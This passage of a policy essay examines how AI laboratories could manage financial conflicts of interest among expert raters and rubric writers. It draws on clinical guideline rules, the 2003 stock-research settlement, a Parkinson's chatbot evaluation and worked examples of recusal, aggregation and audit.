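Organisations that produce guidelines have the most detailed rules. In 2011, the US Institute of Medicine recommended that members of a guideline panel be free of conflicts where possible, that those with conflicts be a minority, that the chair have none, and that funders play no part in writing the guideline. The Guidelines International Network, an association of these organisations, published its principles in 2015. They let an expert with a tie discuss a topic she knows well, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide a recommendation's direction or strength.

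Organisations turn such principles into different rules. The *Society of Surgical Oncology Consensus Statement* on genetic tests for melanoma required chairs to have no relevant financial ties from six months before their appointment until a year after publication, and allowed up to 49% of the other members to have permitted ties. The panel behind *Recommendations for the management of GnRH‐ant for ovarian stimulation* treated sums over $5,000, or direct involvement with a relevant product, as a substantial conflict, and collected declarations at the start and end of its work.

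Many organisations that produce clinical guidelines do not keep to their own conflict-of-interest rules. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, surveyed 60 organisations about their policies. Of the 41 that required a majority of committee members to be free of conflicts, 25 (61%) published a guideline in 2012 in which most members disclosed ties to biomedical companies. Some of those ties may have been unrelated to the guideline's subject, so the number of breaches could be lower. Only 15 of the 60 had a procedure for dealing with violations.

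Campsall and colleagues also counted how many of 18 recommended procedures each organisation used, including recusal from votes and outside review. Each additional procedure was associated with 9% fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32% more against them. At that rate, an organisation with 17 procedures would make only about a third as many favourable recommendations as one with five. The procedures alone are unlikely to have so large an effect. Organisations already wary of industry probably adopt more procedures and also recommend fewer new products.

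Outside scrutiny may have improved enforcement at the National Comprehensive Cancer Network. Members of its guideline panels may not receive more than $20,000 a year from one company or $50,000 in total, excluding research funding, meals, travel and lodging. In 2016, researchers used Open Payments to show that some members were apparently over the limit. *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* (Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2024) found that 83.6% of members who exceeded the limits in 2014 and 2015 stayed on for at least another year, compared with 46.6% for 2017 to 2020. Members within the limits stayed at about the same rate in both periods. The network did not get better at keeping out new members who had exceeded a limit in the year before joining. They made up 2.7% of new members in the early period and 5.5% in the later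 one.

Some of the people who stayed may have done nothing wrong. The network has said that about half of the apparent violations it reviews come from incorrect or misleading entries in Open Payments. A vendor that checks its raters against Open Payments should therefore let them respond to an apparent conflict before it acts.

A majority rule would also have to be adapted for ratings, because a guideline panel meets as a whole, while only two or three people may rate any one answer. If 30% of a laboratory's cardiologists consult for the maker of drug A, the pool satisfies the rule, but a random group of three would contain a majority of consultants about 22% of the time. The laboratory would have to apply the rule to the group rating each question instead of to the pool.

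### Separating the judges from those who gain

In 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle US regulators' charges over biased stock research. They also had to separate analysts from investment bankers, stop bankers from influencing analysts' pay, stop using analysts to help win banking business, and fund independent research for their customers.

The settlement seems to have reduced the bias it targeted. In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), Kadan, Madureira and colleagues found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. Analysts whose bank had a relationship with a company were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, although they were still reluctant to issue negative ones. Recommendations overall, however, became less informative.

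Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) compared the banks that had signed the settlement with banks subject only to the industry's general rule changes. The bias fell substantially at the banks that had signed but persisted at the others. This is better evidence for enforcement than the state disclosure laws provide, because both groups operated in the same market at the same time.

Laboratories could similarly keep staff who sell advertising or arrange health partnerships out of decisions about which experts to hire, what to pay them and which rubrics to accept. This separation would cause little more than inconvenience, but it would not address conflicts of interest created by a rater's own consulting contract.

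A German project tried a similar separation with an AI system in 2026. The Parkinson Stiftung, a patient foundation, commissioned a public chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. Lange, Mardi and colleagues evaluated its first 2,035 conversations in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (2026). The authors included the chatbot's developer and the foundation's president, so the team gave the final decision on critical errors to two neurologists with no commercial, financial or governance tie to either.

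An AI model first sorted the conversations and rated 1,803 of them "good". The two neurologists confirmed five critical events among the conversations escalated to them. They then reviewed a random 100 of the "good" conversations and found critical errors in four, all about medicines. In one, the chatbot inappropriately recommended memantine, a dementia drug, for a patient with Parkinson's dementia. At that rate, about 70 of the 1,803 conversations would contain critical errors, though the 95% interval runs from roughly 30 to 180.

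The random sample was arguably more valuable than the independence of the two neurologists. The developer had written the AI model's sorting criteria, and without the sample the neurologists would have seen only what met those criteria. The neurologists also worked in the same hospital department as the foundation's president, a tie that a financial disclosure form would not show. A laboratory that copies this design should have people without ties write the criteria as well as give the final verdict.

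### Measures particular to AI training

AI laboratories can manage conflicts of interest more easily than guideline panels because they divide the work into thousands of small pieces. A rater with a conflict can skip the questions it affects and rate the rest. Suppose a tenth of raters have a conflict and each conflict affects a twentieth of the questions. The laboratory would lose 10% of its ratings if it dismissed those raters, but only 0.5% if they skipped the affected questions. Software could do most of the screening by searching the answers for product names and checking the makers against each rater's declaration.

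The search for items that require recusal would have to include competing drugs, because a consultant for drug A might underrate drug B even in items that don't mention drug A. Recusal would also have to apply to writing rubrics, since a rubric shapes answers that its author never sees. Recusal by item would still miss a general habit, such as rewarding convenience over price in questions about other diseases, and it cannot remove the influence of an interest that every cardiologist shares.

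Masking product names does not depend on anyone's honesty. In Campsall and colleagues' survey, 72% of organisations referred to products by generic name. This avoids giving a company free publicity, but specialists can still tell which product is meant. A label such as "drug X" hides more, but it has the same limits in everyday rating as in a test for bias, so it works best for nearly identical products.

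Laboratories could offset raters' professional interests by recruiting a mix of raters. Eccles and colleagues cite five studies in which panels from several disciplines all made more conservative recommendations than panels from one. They also warn that members of mixed panels differ in status and knowledge, which can distort the discussion. Raters who work separately avoid that problem, because a pharmacist who never meets the cardiologist cannot defer to her. On employment questions, a laboratory could pair lawyers who represent companies with lawyers who represent workers. This takes more recruiting effort and does not offset interests that both sides share, such as lawyers' interest in people hiring lawyers.

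Robust aggregation, which combines ratings in ways meant to limit the influence of biased raters, takes few resources but is easy to misapply. Taking the median score limits a biased minority's influence, but a majority vote can magnify it when two answers are close. A laboratory that reduces each comparison to a single winner before training could therefore amplify the bias. More complex methods also have drawbacks, since any method that nobody can manipulate performs badly in some cases.

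Using the median can also hide a real danger that only one expert has spotted. Before taking the median, the laboratory could ask for a short reason with every extreme score and have a second expert read it. Extreme scores should be uncommon enough to make this affordable.

Laboratories could also require a published source for every rubric criterion that separates one product from another. This would remove criteria based only on habit or a sales talk, but it would not stop an expert from choosing which true statements to reward. The sources may also be slanted. In Campsall and colleagues' sample, 38% of guideline committee members had disclosed ties to biomedical companies, so a rubric based on guidelines could bring back the influence the laboratory had tried to remove. Trials and systematic reviews are a safer basis for facts, although companies pay for many trials too. Where a laboratory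 relies on guidelines, it could prefer those whose voting members had no financial ties.

A second expert without ties could then review the rubric, and would have to look for omissions as well as errors. In ClinConsensus, the Chinese medical test, checking took two to four hours per case. At the $130 to $180 an hour that Mercor offers cardiologists, a review would cost $260 to $720 per rubric, or up to $720,000 for a thousand rubrics. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) puts the total cost of developing Thomson Reuters' model for legal, tax and journalistic work at about $40 million, including pay for experts. A thousand reviews would add less than 2% to a budget of that size.

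### The measures applied to drug A and drug B

Suppose the cardiologist who consults for drug A's maker compares two equally good answers, and doctors without ties choose between them at random. The table shows how often drug A would win under different arrangements. She always picks drug A in one column and picks it 57.4% of the time in the other, a rate based on the larger of the two clear differences in the study of cancer prescribing.

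| Who decides | Drug A wins if she always picks it | Drug A wins if she picks it 57.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant alone | 100% | 57.4% |
| The consultant and an untied doctor, with a neutral expert settling disagreements | 75% | 53.7% |
| The consultant and two untied doctors, by majority | 75% | 53.7% |
| The consultant, an equally biased consultant for drug B and an untied doctor, by majority | 50% | 50% |
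| Untied doctors only | 50% | 50% |

When a consultant with ties to drug A and a doctor without ties rate the same answers, adding a neutral expert to settle their disagreements only halves the slant toward drug A. If the doctor also picks drug A, there is no disagreement and the neutral expert never sees the question. The result is the same as a majority vote among the three. A neutral expert is more useful when neither of the first two raters has ties, because their disagreement is then probably about medicine.

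The biases of opposed consultants cancel out exactly only if they are equal. If one consultant favors drug B by 1.7 percentage points and the other favors drug A by 7.4, drug A still wins about 53% of the time. The laboratory also pays for three ratings but gets, in effect, one doctor's independent opinion. Recusing consultants from the items where they have a conflict gives the same result for less money, provided that the laboratory knows about the tie and has someone else to ask.

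For a rubric, a second review would be the better choice. The consultant's rubric gives five points for convenient dosing, which favours drug A. A reviewer without ties sees that drug B is cheaper and that the rubric ignores price, so she adds five points for discussing cost, without having to prove that the consultant was biased. The best case for drug A can now earn the same score as the best case for drug B, and an answer that discusses both dosing and cost earns more.

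### Scarcity and deterrence

The most serious practical objection is that experts without ties may be hard to find. Most American cardiologists have received something from industry, so a laboratory that accepted only those who had received nothing would have far fewer to choose from. Those left might also know less, as seems to have happened on FDA committees after Congress tightened the rules. The shortage would be smaller if the laboratory asked only about recent payments from the makers of the drugs being discussed. Saririan and colleagues cite research suggesting that the cancer network's own member institutions may employ enough experts without excessive ties.

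A laboratory can also use a consultant's knowledge without giving her a vote, as the Guidelines International Network allows. She could write a short note on drug A's side effects, with references, for the other raters to read before they choose. They might still adopt her view, but they could check her references. Someone who knew drug B equally well could also write a note.

A second objection is that questions about money will put recruits off. No one seems to have measured this among expert raters. McCartney reports that British health professionals want clear guidance on what to declare and generally favour a central system for declaring it. This suggests that vague and repeated forms annoy people more than the principle does. Raters are probably also more willing to declare a consulting contract if they expect to skip a few questions than if they expect to lose all their work.

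### The laboratory's own interests

All of these measures depend on the laboratory wanting neutral answers, but it may have its own stake in them. OpenAI sells a product for clinicians and has worked with the drug maker Sanofi. In January 2026 it announced plans to test advertising in ChatGPT, while promising that advertisements would not influence answers. A laboratory that took advertising money from the maker of drug A would have less reason to look hard for a slant towards that drug, even if nobody in the company had asked for one.

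Thomson Reuters owns the legal research service Westlaw and also trains its own model for legal work. Its developers reward the model for citing sources accurately, which is what a lawyer would want. But the company would have a stake in any decision about whether to reward citations to a paid database more than citations to a free court website. There is no sign that it has favoured its own products in this way.

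Guideline organisations have handled their own financial interests badly. Campsall and colleagues found that 60 of 95 organisations received money from biomedical companies, but only 4 of their 290 guidelines disclosed the organisation's financial relationship with industry. Declarations from individual experts can make a process look open while the institution's own income remains undisclosed.

A vendor is poorly placed to check a laboratory, because the laboratory is its customer. An auditor whom the laboratory chooses and pays would be in much the same position as a credit rating agency that bond issuers pay. Regulators could check laboratories, but the European and American rules covered earlier do not specifically address raters' interests. Independent researchers may be the most realistic option for now. Their work on the cancer network came shortly before the network's enforcement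 improved, but they could do that work only because the members' names and payments were public.

Raters' names should probably stay private, so a laboratory would have to give researchers confidential access to the declarations and ratings and let them publish what they found. The researchers could then run the linked comparison of ratings themselves and check whether recusals had happened. Hospitals and insurers that buy these models could make such access a condition of purchase.

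The laboratory should not choose the researchers alone. In the Lyme disease settlement, the attorney general and the medical society jointly chose the ethicist who screened the new panel. A laboratory could similarly share the choice with a patient organisation, as long as the organisation also declared which drug companies fund it.
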